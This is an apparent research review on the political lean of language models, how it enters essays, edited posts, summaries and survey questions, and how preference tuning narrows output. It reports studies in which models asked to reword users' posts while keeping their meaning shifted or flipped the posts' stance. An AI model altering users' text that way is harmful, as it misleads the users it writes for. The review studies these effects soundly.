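The companies come in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The levels are very different, though, probably not mainly because the models are newer. Anthropic's prompts specify which side to argue, so a high score means the model will argue either side well on request. The *Post* left that choice to the model. A designer who asks for "a question about the death penalty" does the same, and so gets the model's default framing.

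OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, writing five versions for each topic from different political perspectives. An automated grader checked the replies for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often its answers to political questions are biased.

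Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, and found that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. Anthropic did check its grader against GPT-5, but its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but avoided the request.

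Anthropic still runs this kind of test on new models. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in 2026, had results similar to those of earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

### What would count as neutral?

Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Much of the disagreement over test results comes from different standards of neutrality.

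One standard for neutrality is public opinion. Schaul points out that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against it, so by this standard both models are left of neutral. But the result depends on the choice of public. A model that matched American opinion on capital punishment would be at odds with the law in every European Union country. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that the centre of the Political Compass represents the average view of any present-day public, so it does not solve this problem. Public opinion is an especially poor standard for survey questions, because wording that favours the majority's view in proportion to its support will push people towards the answer most of them already give.

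Another standard is an equal hearing for both sides, which Anthropic tries to measure and readers in Hall's data preferred. It is hard to decide which positions deserve a hearing. In 2024, when a user asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that this was for each person to decide. Harrison also reports Hall's worry that neutral answers can favour the status quo. In an extreme case from Barmettler's referendums, Grok treated left and right alike but was heavily biased against change. It voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice.

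Some critics would instead judge a model's answers against the evidence. The Decoder objects that a few right-leaning positions in the *Post*'s test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so giving them equal space would distort the facts. Human rights are a matter of values as well as evidence, but the point about science is fair. That point applies less to the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who mostly chose questions that facts alone cannot settle.

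An equal hearing suits value questions best of these standards, provided it is applied to the whole set of wordings and not to each one. Factual claims inside a framing, such as the claim that executions deter murder, still need supporting evidence, whichever side they help.

### Where the lean comes from

The training text probably causes part of the lean. Rozado compared models' writing with speeches in Congress and found that the language of all the conversational models was closer to that of Democrats. Base models leaned the same way, but less, and their lean has to come from the training text because they have had no post-training. The training text could also explain why models from different countries resemble one another. Barmettler found no link between a model's score on the Swiss questionnaire and its country of origin, and the flagship models agreed with each other more than members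 of the same Swiss party did.

Post-training appears to strengthen the lean. Besides Rozado's comparison, Barmettler's review cites Faulborn and colleagues, who found that base models started near the centre and moved left with tuning. Barmettler considers RLHF the likely mechanism, because Santurkar and colleagues found that it moved models' opinions towards those of liberal and higher-income people. The role of the raters' own politics is less clear, because comparing models before and after post-training cannot separate the raters' influence from that of example answers or company guidelines. Raters may also reward agreement, which would fit Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models followed the asker's politics.

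Developers' policies explain the differences between models better than they explain the lean the models share. Google says it designs Gemini to give balanced responses, and in the *Post*'s test it mostly did. Grok leaned left on many topics but took a wholly right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public views and leads The Decoder to suspect deliberate intervention. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, but Arya still gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

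## Does a model's lean enter the text it writes for other people?

The left-leaning answers that models give to questionnaires matter to a designer who uses a model to word questions only if the same lean appears in text the model writes for other people. Researchers have looked for it in essays, edited social media posts, news summaries and reports of public debates, and to a small extent in survey questions. The lean does carry over, but unevenly, and in some tasks a tendency towards the centre is stronger.

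### Essays, poems and blog posts

The largest test uses requests that people really made. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, started from 1.77 million prompts that users had sent to chatbots. They filtered these for political content, grouped them by topic and drew up a list of 212 issues. Four graduate students then went through the prompts that asked for help with writing and cut out the issue, which left a reusable template. One user had written "write me a positive poeem about trump getting indicted", and the template became "write me a poeem about", followed by a gap. The students kept the spelling mistakes but removed words like "positive", because the researchers wanted to control the stance themselves. They did this by giving every issue a neutral form ("capitalism"), a positive form ("capitalism being good") and a negative form ("capitalism being bad"). With 3,916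 distinct templates, the number of prompts is

$$212 \times 3 \times 3{,}916 = 2{,}490{,}576.$$

The researchers tested ten models on a sample of 1,000 templates, or 636,000 prompts. Another model sorted the responses into five classes, from purely favourable to purely unfavourable, with a sixth class for refusals. It sometimes confused "purely" with "mostly", but almost never classified a favourable text as unfavourable.

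Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral form fell into one class. The ten models had default stances on 74–85% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and was neutral on 69 of them, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44. Some of these stances would draw few objections. The issues include 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence, and GPT-4o-mini stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, which Americans disagree about.

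On 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered matching questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on issues. They scored each group and each model from −1 (entirely against) to +1 (entirely in favour). The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), while all the models wrote mostly against it (about −0.5). The exact distances deserve little weight, because the volunteers may not represent American voters and the 20 issues are just the ones that had matching questions. The lean toward Democrats agrees with the results from questionnaires and from readers.

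The models' default lean also affected their texts when the prompt told them which side to take. GPT-4o-mini followed the negative instruction on 93% of issues and the positive one on 79%, often with a hedge that mentioned the other side. Across issues, the more often a model wrote purely favourable texts when the prompt named no side, the less often it wrote a purely unfavourable one on request (a correlation of −0.58). So a designer who asks for one framing on each side of an issue may get one firm text and one hedged one.

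The ten models were also much alike. To measure this, the researchers took the share of each model's responses in each class and compared the shares of two models, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its average over the issues was below 0.03 for every pair of models, and Röttger and colleagues call the models extremely similar. That description is a little too strong, because if one model writes favourably 60% of the time and unfavourably 40%, and another does the reverse, their divergence is only 0.029. Still, they found very few issues with a clear difference between models. The two largest differences concerned Chinese politics, where the Chinese models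 Qwen and DeepSeek were neutral or favourable and the others were more critical.

### Writing in favour of whatever the prompt names

Newer models differ more from one another. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined translations of 77 IssueBench templates with 107 policy proposals. Most of the proposals came from online guides that match voters with parties. When the prompt took no side, OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 mostly wrote purely favourable text on 50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 38. Grok was also well to the right of the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

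None of the six models wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The proposals point in different political directions, so this can't be a lean to the left or right. The five models other than Grok leaned towards introducing a third legal gender (+0.83), but they leaned almost as far towards repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which Sweden's most conservative parties want. They also leaned towards prison sentences for children. *MillStone* (2025), which has models take a position, reports a similar pattern. All five models tested on its full set of issues chose the "pro" side more than half the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 79% of the time.

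The prompts probably explain part of this. Bruinsma and colleagues give, as an example of a neutral prompt, a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which leaves little room for arguments against it. IssueBench may have a milder form of the same problem, since phrases like "helping the homeless" describe a goal more than a dispute. Bruinsma and colleagues have also not yet finished checking their automatic labels against human ones.

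But designers also write prompts like these. If one asks for questions about banning facial recognition, the model may supply reasons for a ban, and likewise for permitting it. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever a statement proposes, which would push their answers in the same direction.

The Swedish study also compared the models with political parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. The scale also makes closeness hard to interpret. The parties' positions are all ±1 or ±2, so a perfectly balanced model would be 1 or 2 points from every party on every issue, and would look closest to the party with the mildest positions.

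### Edits that should have kept the meaning

Some designers will write a question themselves and ask a model only to reword it. The closest evidence on this is *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine models to improve human-written Twitter posts and to draft new posts from single-sentence arguments, on 13 contested topics, while keeping "the user's voice and meaning".

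The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers that compared it with human texts of known stance. If the original scores $x_i$ and the model's version scores $y_i$, the shift is

$$\beta_i = y_i - x_i.$$

A post that goes from 0.30 to 0.42 has a shift of +0.12. Where the data allowed, the sample for each topic had equal numbers of posts in favour and against. With this balance, a model that only softened every post would lower the scores of favourable posts and raise those of unfavourable ones, so the shifts would roughly cancel. An average shift away from zero therefore means that the model favours a side. When Google's Gemma 3 12B edited the Twitter posts, the average shift was in favour on every topic except atheism, where it was against. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though on a few topics the shift was too small to distinguish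 from chance.

The main analysis excluded posts whose stance had flipped completely, on the reasonable assumption that users would notice the change. The researchers report these flips separately, and they are the easiest results to picture. In the table, the first three topics are from the editing task and the last two are from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
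|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some of these flips must be errors by the classifiers, which were right about 82% of the time on feminism and 83% on gun control. The researchers selected only originals that the classifiers scored correctly, so any mistake on the new version would look like a flip. Random mistakes would produce flips in both directions, but these numbers are very lopsided. A more serious problem is that a classifier trained on rude tweets may label polished prose as feminist. When the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the results changed as expected, and the shift in favour of abortion shrank and even reversed as the viewpoint became more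 conservative. That is good evidence that the scores track stance, but it doesn't rule out a constant error on some topics.

To see whether the edits followed the models' own opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model complete the sentence "Regarding [topic], I believe that..." and scored the result in the same way. Across models and topics, the stated opinion and the average shift had a correlation of 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Atheism is the clearest exception. The models spoke well of it when asked directly, but most of them made posts about it less favorable when editing. Nobody has explained why. Perhaps many of the atheist tweets mock religion, and a politer version of such a tweet sounds less atheist. GPT-5.6 Luna's flips on atheism don't show the pattern, so it may be fading. A designer can't safely use a model's answer to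 a question to predict how the model will reword it.

Instructions can also create a slant. The social network X lets users ask Grok to explain a post, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the context Grok added supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's prompt.

### The pull towards the centre

In news summaries, by contrast, models often produce centrist text even when asked for a slant. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,000 political news articles and asked for four short summaries of each: faithful, centrist, left-wing and right-wing. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. It labelled 89–97% of the centrist summaries as centre. The left-wing and right-wing summaries often didn't get the intended label, and most of those were also labelled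 centre. Grok 4 followed the instructions best, with 95% of its left-wing summaries and 83% of its right-wing ones labelled as intended. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, the figures were only 12% and 7%.

Some of the summaries that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, called centrist may have had a slant that a human reader would see. When Kennedy and colleagues had the same models label human-written articles, Gemini and the other commercial models chose "centre" too often. Gemini's agreement with the reference labels was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge is less likely to explain the large differences between models, because it scored them all in the same way.

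All nine models were also worse at writing right-wing framings than left-wing ones. If GPT-5 were asked for 100 left-wing summaries and 100 right-wing ones, about 89 of the left-wing summaries and 60 of the right-wing ones would have the requested slant. A designer who requested equal numbers of each without checking the results would end up with a set that leans left.

A centred text still frames the issue, so a model's pull towards the centre is not a cure for slant. Suppose a model introduces a question about AI assistants and crime by writing that some people put safety first, others put privacy first, and a balance is hard to find. This presents the issue as a trade-off between two goods. A respondent who thinks that companies have no business policing their customers, or that anyone who learns of a planned murder has a duty to report it, now has to answer a question about balance. The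 centre also depends on which two positions the writer treats as the ends. A centred wording may be sensible for a survey that uses only one wording, but a designer who wants many variants needs them to differ.

Readers don't always find a model's default text balanced. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats an answer as neutral if people on both sides of the issue approve of it about equally. Models' default answers did worse than deliberately balanced ones. Approval was lower either on both sides or mainly among conservatives. One participant objected that Claude, writing about birthright citizenship, had called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend".

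### Whose views a summary leaves out

Some designers take their questions from what the public has already said, as Jigsaw did in We the People. A model then has to condense hundreds of comments and can drop the less common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. The models summarised the opinions, and another model, built for the purpose, rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

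People who considered themselves in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality. The researchers also looked for unusual opinions automatically, by finding comments far in meaning from others on the same side or topic. One was that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap (0.001–0.002), so group size doesn't explain the result.

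The two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Many of those who described themselves as a minority wrote hesitantly, for instance that more data on tariffs was needed, and their views were often quite common. A summary may leave them out because they made no clear claim. People with unusual arguments are underrepresented because a summary focuses on what many people said.

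The scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. Any short summary leaves something out, and people may leave out the same things, judging by the ratings of the human mediators in the Habermas Machine experiment. But rare arguments are much of what a designer hopes to find by consulting the public. For instance, only one comment in a thousand might mention the novelist or the banned protest in the crime-reporting example.

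### Questionnaires written by models

The few studies of model-written questionnaires focus on general quality. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, had GPT-4o write statements about trust in the US government for people to agree or disagree with. Other copies of the model then played 50 fictional respondents in trial interviews, and another copy reviewed the results and rewrote the ten statements that seemed to cause problems. The researchers asked 238 Americans with degrees in politics, psychology or related subjects, as well as 13 experts, to rate statements from the original and revised versions.

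The experts found the rewritten statements more biased than the first drafts, with averages of 3.13 and 2.83 on a five-point scale. The larger group saw no difference (3.48 and 3.50). Both of its averages are above the midpoint, so these raters seem to have found both versions somewhat biased. One rater called the adjectives in the rewritten versions "a little leading". For example, the model had changed a statement that Congress acts in citizens' best interests to say that Congress "consistently prioritizes" those interests "over political agendas".

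Both versions came from a model, so the ratings can't show whether a person would have done better. Some raters also seem to have judged the government instead of the wording, since one preferred a statement because the government doesn't keep all its promises. All five first drafts printed in the main text praise Congress or the government, so respondents who tend to agree with statements would appear more trusting than they are. The ratings don't cover this problem, which Kaufman's human-written statements also had.

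In a second experiment, GPT-4o adapted an American survey on climate change for South Africa. It suggested changes to 5 of the 30 questions, and 118 South Africans rated the old and new versions. They rated the new ones slightly less biased (2.51 against 2.58), though the difference could be due to chance. In side-by-side comparisons, they chose the new version as clearer for four of the five questions.

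One of the original questions asked what respondents thought was causing global warming, assuming that it was happening, and included the answer "None of the above because global warming isn't happening". GPT-4o removed that answer because it contradicted the assumption. The change is logical and makes the question read better, but people who deny global warming lost the only option written for them and had to choose "Other" or "Don't know". A rater judging clarity would have little reason to object to the change.

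Adhikari and colleagues warn that the centre-left lean of language models could affect questionnaires on political subjects. They recommend further checks for this but did not measure it themselves.

In *AI for Survey Design*, Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026) had five models write survey questions on work, living conditions and politics, with three kinds of prompt. The questions differed strikingly between models and between prompts. OpenAI's closed models were generally more consistent than Meta's Llama models, and prompts that told the model to reason step by step gave the best results. The researchers rated quality with the Survey Quality Predictor, which estimates it from a question's form and language. The tool can't be expected to find slant. Framings A and B of the crime-reporting question, for example, have nearly the same form and length and would probably get similar scores.

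In other work, models review questions that people wrote. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025), for example, collected feedback from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 262 questions from established surveys.

No published study appears to have had a model write many questions on contested issues and then tested whether the set as a whole favours one side. Indirect evidence makes some slant likely. Essays, edited posts and the short answers in the *Washington Post*'s test resemble a designer's task more than a political quiz does, and on American issues they mostly lean towards the Democratic side. But the slant varies by issue and by model, and the Swedish results suggest that the wording of the request can matter as much as the model's own lean.

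The size of the slant is much less certain. Survey questions are supposed to be neutral, and models have probably seen thousands of professional examples in training, so a plain question may come out less slanted than an essay on the same issue, where argument is expected. The convention of neutrality does less to limit slant when the designer wants each wording to raise a consideration, as framings A and B do, because the model then has to choose which considerations to use and how persuasively to put them. Apparently nobody has yet shown such model-written framings to randomly assigned groups, so there is no figure to compare with the 40-point gap that Sniderman and Theriault produced with two human-written openings.

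## Why does preference tuning narrow what a model writes?

A base model learns from text that frames most public issues in many ways, and it can produce most of those framings. Preference tuning makes some framings much more likely than others, even when raters are almost evenly divided. For a choice between two framings, we can calculate the size of the effect with a few lines of algebra.

### From a 60% preference to a reward

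Suppose a base model drafts wordings of the crime-reporting question. Half of its drafts open with public safety, as framing A does, and half with privacy, as framing B does. The developer shows raters pairs of drafts, one of each kind, and 60% prefer A. They may find it better written or agree with it, but the training uses only their choices, so their reasons make no difference.

In RLHF, the reward model gives each draft a score $r$. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

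$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Fitting the scores to the raters' choices brings this probability to 0.6. The odds are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. At this stage, the raters' 60–40 split can still be recovered from the gap.

The loss comes when the developer adjusts the language model to earn high scores. A model that always wrote A would earn slightly more on average than one that mixed A and B, so a model trained on the score alone would end up writing only A. To prevent such extremes, developers subtract a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_0$. The tuned model $\pi$ maximises

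$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With only two framings, let $x$ be the tuned model's share of A and $x_0$ the starting share. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$x\,r_A + (1-x)\,r_B - \beta\left[x\ln\frac{x}{x_0} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-x_0}\right].$$

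Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0} + \frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With any number of possible texts, the optimum has the same form. Tuning multiplies each text's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

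Because the raters' odds are raised to the power $1/\beta$, a light penalty turns a modest preference into a nearly absolute one:

| Penalty weight β | Multiplier on the odds of A | Share of drafts with framing A | Chance that 20 independent drafts contain no B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 71% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

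At β = 0.1, a designer who asks for twenty drafts will probably not see the privacy framing in any of them, even though four in ten raters preferred it.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the same result in a slightly different form in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a text to its rival, the tuned probability of that text is proportional to its starting probability times $p^{1/\beta}$. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, the lower half of the table. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one answer, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

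The result also depends on the base model's starting shares. If the base model had written A in only 10% of its drafts, tuning at β = 1 would raise that to 14%, well short of the raters' 60%. At β = 0.1, it would rise to 87%. With a light penalty, tuning can therefore make the raters' majority choice dominant even when the base model strongly favored the alternative.

The same arithmetic can produce slant as well as lost diversity. If raters lean slightly to one side on an issue, the tuned model can lean heavily to that side and rarely write the other side's framings. This could help explain why post-training seems to strengthen models' political lean.

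Slocum and colleagues argue that β, the weight on the KL penalty, controls both how closely the model keeps to the fluent text it started from and how varied its output is. A developer who lowers β to get better answers therefore also gets less variety. They describe this as the KL penalty causing the loss of diversity, which is confusing because removing the penalty would reduce diversity further, and the model would write only A.

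### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that one score per text can explain the raters' choices. That always works for two framings, but it fails for three if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The derivation also assumes that the reward model learns the exact gap, that the language model can change the share of each framing freely, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model with more of its original variety.

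The 60% figure is a bigger uncertainty, because few preference datasets can contain many pairs of survey questions that differ only in whether they mention safety or privacy. The reward model has to score such drafts by generalizing from other requests, and the resulting gap could be larger or smaller than 0.405, or favour B. The calculation shows why small preferences grow, but not which framing a particular chatbot will drop.

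Developers sometimes want a model to give the majority's answer more often than raters chose it. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 80% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum and 20% slip, a model that always gives the majority's answer is an improvement. Preference tuning treats value questions the same way, as if the minority had made a mistake.

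### Familiar text, narrow examples and runaway winners

Raters can narrow a model's output even if they have no view on the issue. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a "typicality bias" in people who compare answers, who systematically favour text that feels familiar. According to the summary of this finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

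A small addition to the formula shows why this matters. Suppose that raters' scores include a bonus for familiarity, equal to $\tau$ times the logarithm of the starting probability. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\tau/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the rest of the score. If τ and β are both 0.1, tuning squares the starting probabilities. An opening about a novelist's false alarm that was a hundred times rarer than one about a victim becomes ten thousand times rarer, although nobody disliked it. More raters, or raters with more varied politics, would not help if they all share this taste.

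Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model before any rater compares two answers. A developer who supplies one example answer per prompt trains the model to put all its probability on that answer. Skobelev and colleagues found that a small set of examples can reduce variety even when the examples come from many people. They fine-tuned four small models on answers to opinion surveys, including Qwen3.5-2B, which started with about as much variety as the human respondents. Early in its fine-tuning on an American survey, two of its answers to the same question matched more than twice as often as two people's answers did, and its variety recovered only as the number of examples grew. In earlier work they cite, some model families lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO, a preference-tuning method, so preference tuning is not always the main cause.

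*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) identifies a further cause in the training process. A model learns from its own samples, so training reinforces common answers more often. Suppose 40% of drafts use framing A, 30% use an equally good framing B, and 30% are poor. A and B earn the same reward, but A's score inside the model rises a third faster because A comes up more. That widens A's lead over B, which makes A's score rise faster again.

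Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, even between equally good outcomes, and say that a KL penalty only counteracts it. But their equation implies that collapse requires some outcomes to be worse than others. The updates depend on how far each outcome's reward is above the average, so they are zero if every outcome earns the same reward. Real training usually does include some worse answers. The experiments used grid worlds, reasoning puzzles and molecules, and none involved opinions.

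### Training a model towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested the narrowing on values directly. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a value dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained separate copies of three models towards each end of six dimensions, and left all questions about work and family out of the training.

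The researchers measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the answer a model gives when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which it chooses the answer for either end when told to. Recognition is the share on which it can identify the answer that matches each end, without having to adopt it. The researchers also trained models on political questions from Pew surveys, towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. The table gives supervised fine-tuning results on questions left out of training, for Llama 3.1 on everyday values and for the political version. The results are averaged over both training directions, so the default starts at 50%.

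| | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday values, before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further practice at recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Political questions, before training | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| After one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| After further practice at recognition | 90% | 66% | 64% |

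The default collapse spread to questions about work and family, topics not used in training, where the model chose the trained side 99% of the time. This suggests that training changed something as general as a preference for individual choice, not just the answers to particular questions. A developer who tunes a model on medical or workplace advice might therefore also change how it frames questions about policing.

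The models' default answers changed before their steerability fell. Dierking and colleagues asked whether steering failed because the models could not identify the other side's answer or because they would not give it. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognize the requested answer. Only on a smaller set could a model identify that answer and still not choose it, as it would if it were refusing. Training the models on recognition alone, with no instructions to adopt a view, then restored most of their steerability and barely changed their default answers.

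Part of this has a simpler explanation. A question counts as recognised only if the model picks the right answer for both ends, so a model that always picks the trained side's option scores zero, even if it can tell the options apart. When the researchers removed the options and let the models write freely, the models stayed much more steerable. On a scale where 7 means an answer fully takes the requested side and 4 means it is balanced, scores for answers written for the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The same model had almost never chosen that side in the multiple-choice test. The political results don't fit the recognition account well either, because recognition rose during one-sided training while steerability fell. Dierking and colleagues say that they have not shown that one loss causes the other, and that the recognition and steering prompts are similarly worded.

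The free-text result is more relevant to a designer. A model with a collapsed default will seldom write the privacy framing unprompted, but it can probably still do so on request, perhaps less forcefully. IssueBench found a similar pattern in released models, which hedged more when asked to write against their default.

The experiments with RLHF come closer to the calculation for framings A and B. Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so their β of 10 is a weight of 0.1. When all the preference labels favoured one side, the tuned model's default was on that side for 57% of questions at a weight of 0.1, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. The share rose as the weight fell, which is the direction the formula gives. With a heavier penalty, models mostly stayed on the side they had favoured before training, which also fits the formula because the starting odds then count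 for more.

The researchers also mixed labels for the other side into the data. At a weight of 0.001, a 75/25 split moved the default to 93% of questions, as far as unanimous labels did. A 55/45 split moved it to only 70%. By the formula, both should have reached nearly 100%. They fell short probably because each reward model was trained only briefly, on fewer than 260 comparisons. A 75/25 split implies a score gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, but the reward models typically learned gaps between 0.03 and 0.26. With the 55/45 split, they often scored the minority's answer higher. A company with millions of comparisons would measure a small majority more precisely, so the amplification could be closer to what the formula predicts.

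All of this training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it describes commercial models, whose developers combine many objectives. But their results show that the narrowing can spread to topics the training didn't cover.

### Separating the two jobs of the penalty

If training causes the narrowing, a developer could change the training. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own weight:

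$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many texts. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_0)$ is high when the model writes things that the starting model would have found unlikely. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. For the two framings, the optimum is now

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

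With β still at 0.1, raising α to 0.2 lowers the share of framing A from 98.3% to 88%, and the chance that twenty drafts contain no B from 71% to about 8%. At α = 1, the model writes A 60% of the time, which exactly matches the raters' split.

With that last setting, α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model can produce badly formed text unless the reward penalizes it enough. The formula raises the starting odds to the power 0.1, so a text that was a million times less likely than another under the starting model becomes only about four times less likely. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between the two extremes.

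They tried the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and compared it with DPO. The usual way to get more variety from a finished model is to raise its temperature, a setting that makes the odds of each possible next word more even. The new method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure, and on six it also beat the more refined sampling methods. Stories by the ordinary DPO model kept using the same doctor's name. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but some stories turned into nonsense.

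The researchers also had the models write 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test, and used a GPT model to score how much each answer agreed with the statement. The stances varied more than with ordinary DPO. They varied only about as much as with DPO at the higher temperature, but the answers stayed readable.

In preference tuning, the raters' preferences set the target, and the developer decides how closely the model follows it. If the model writes framings in proportion to those preferences, its output is only as fair as the pool of raters. Suppose 60% of them prefer framing A because the company recruited mostly people who worry about crime. Such a model will then write framing A 60% of the time.

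### Setting the mix of stances directly

Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer should choose the mix of perspectives instead. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty, with weight $\gamma$, for the distance between the stances in the model's output, $p$, and a target mix, $q$. In theory, the share of each stance $s$ then lies between what ordinary tuning would produce and the target:

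$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w}, \qquad w=\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}$$

Suppose the target is an even split between the safety and privacy framings. Ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 gives A a share of 98.3%. Adding the second penalty with a weight of 0.1 reduces this to 88%, and a weight of 0.9 reduces it to 60%.

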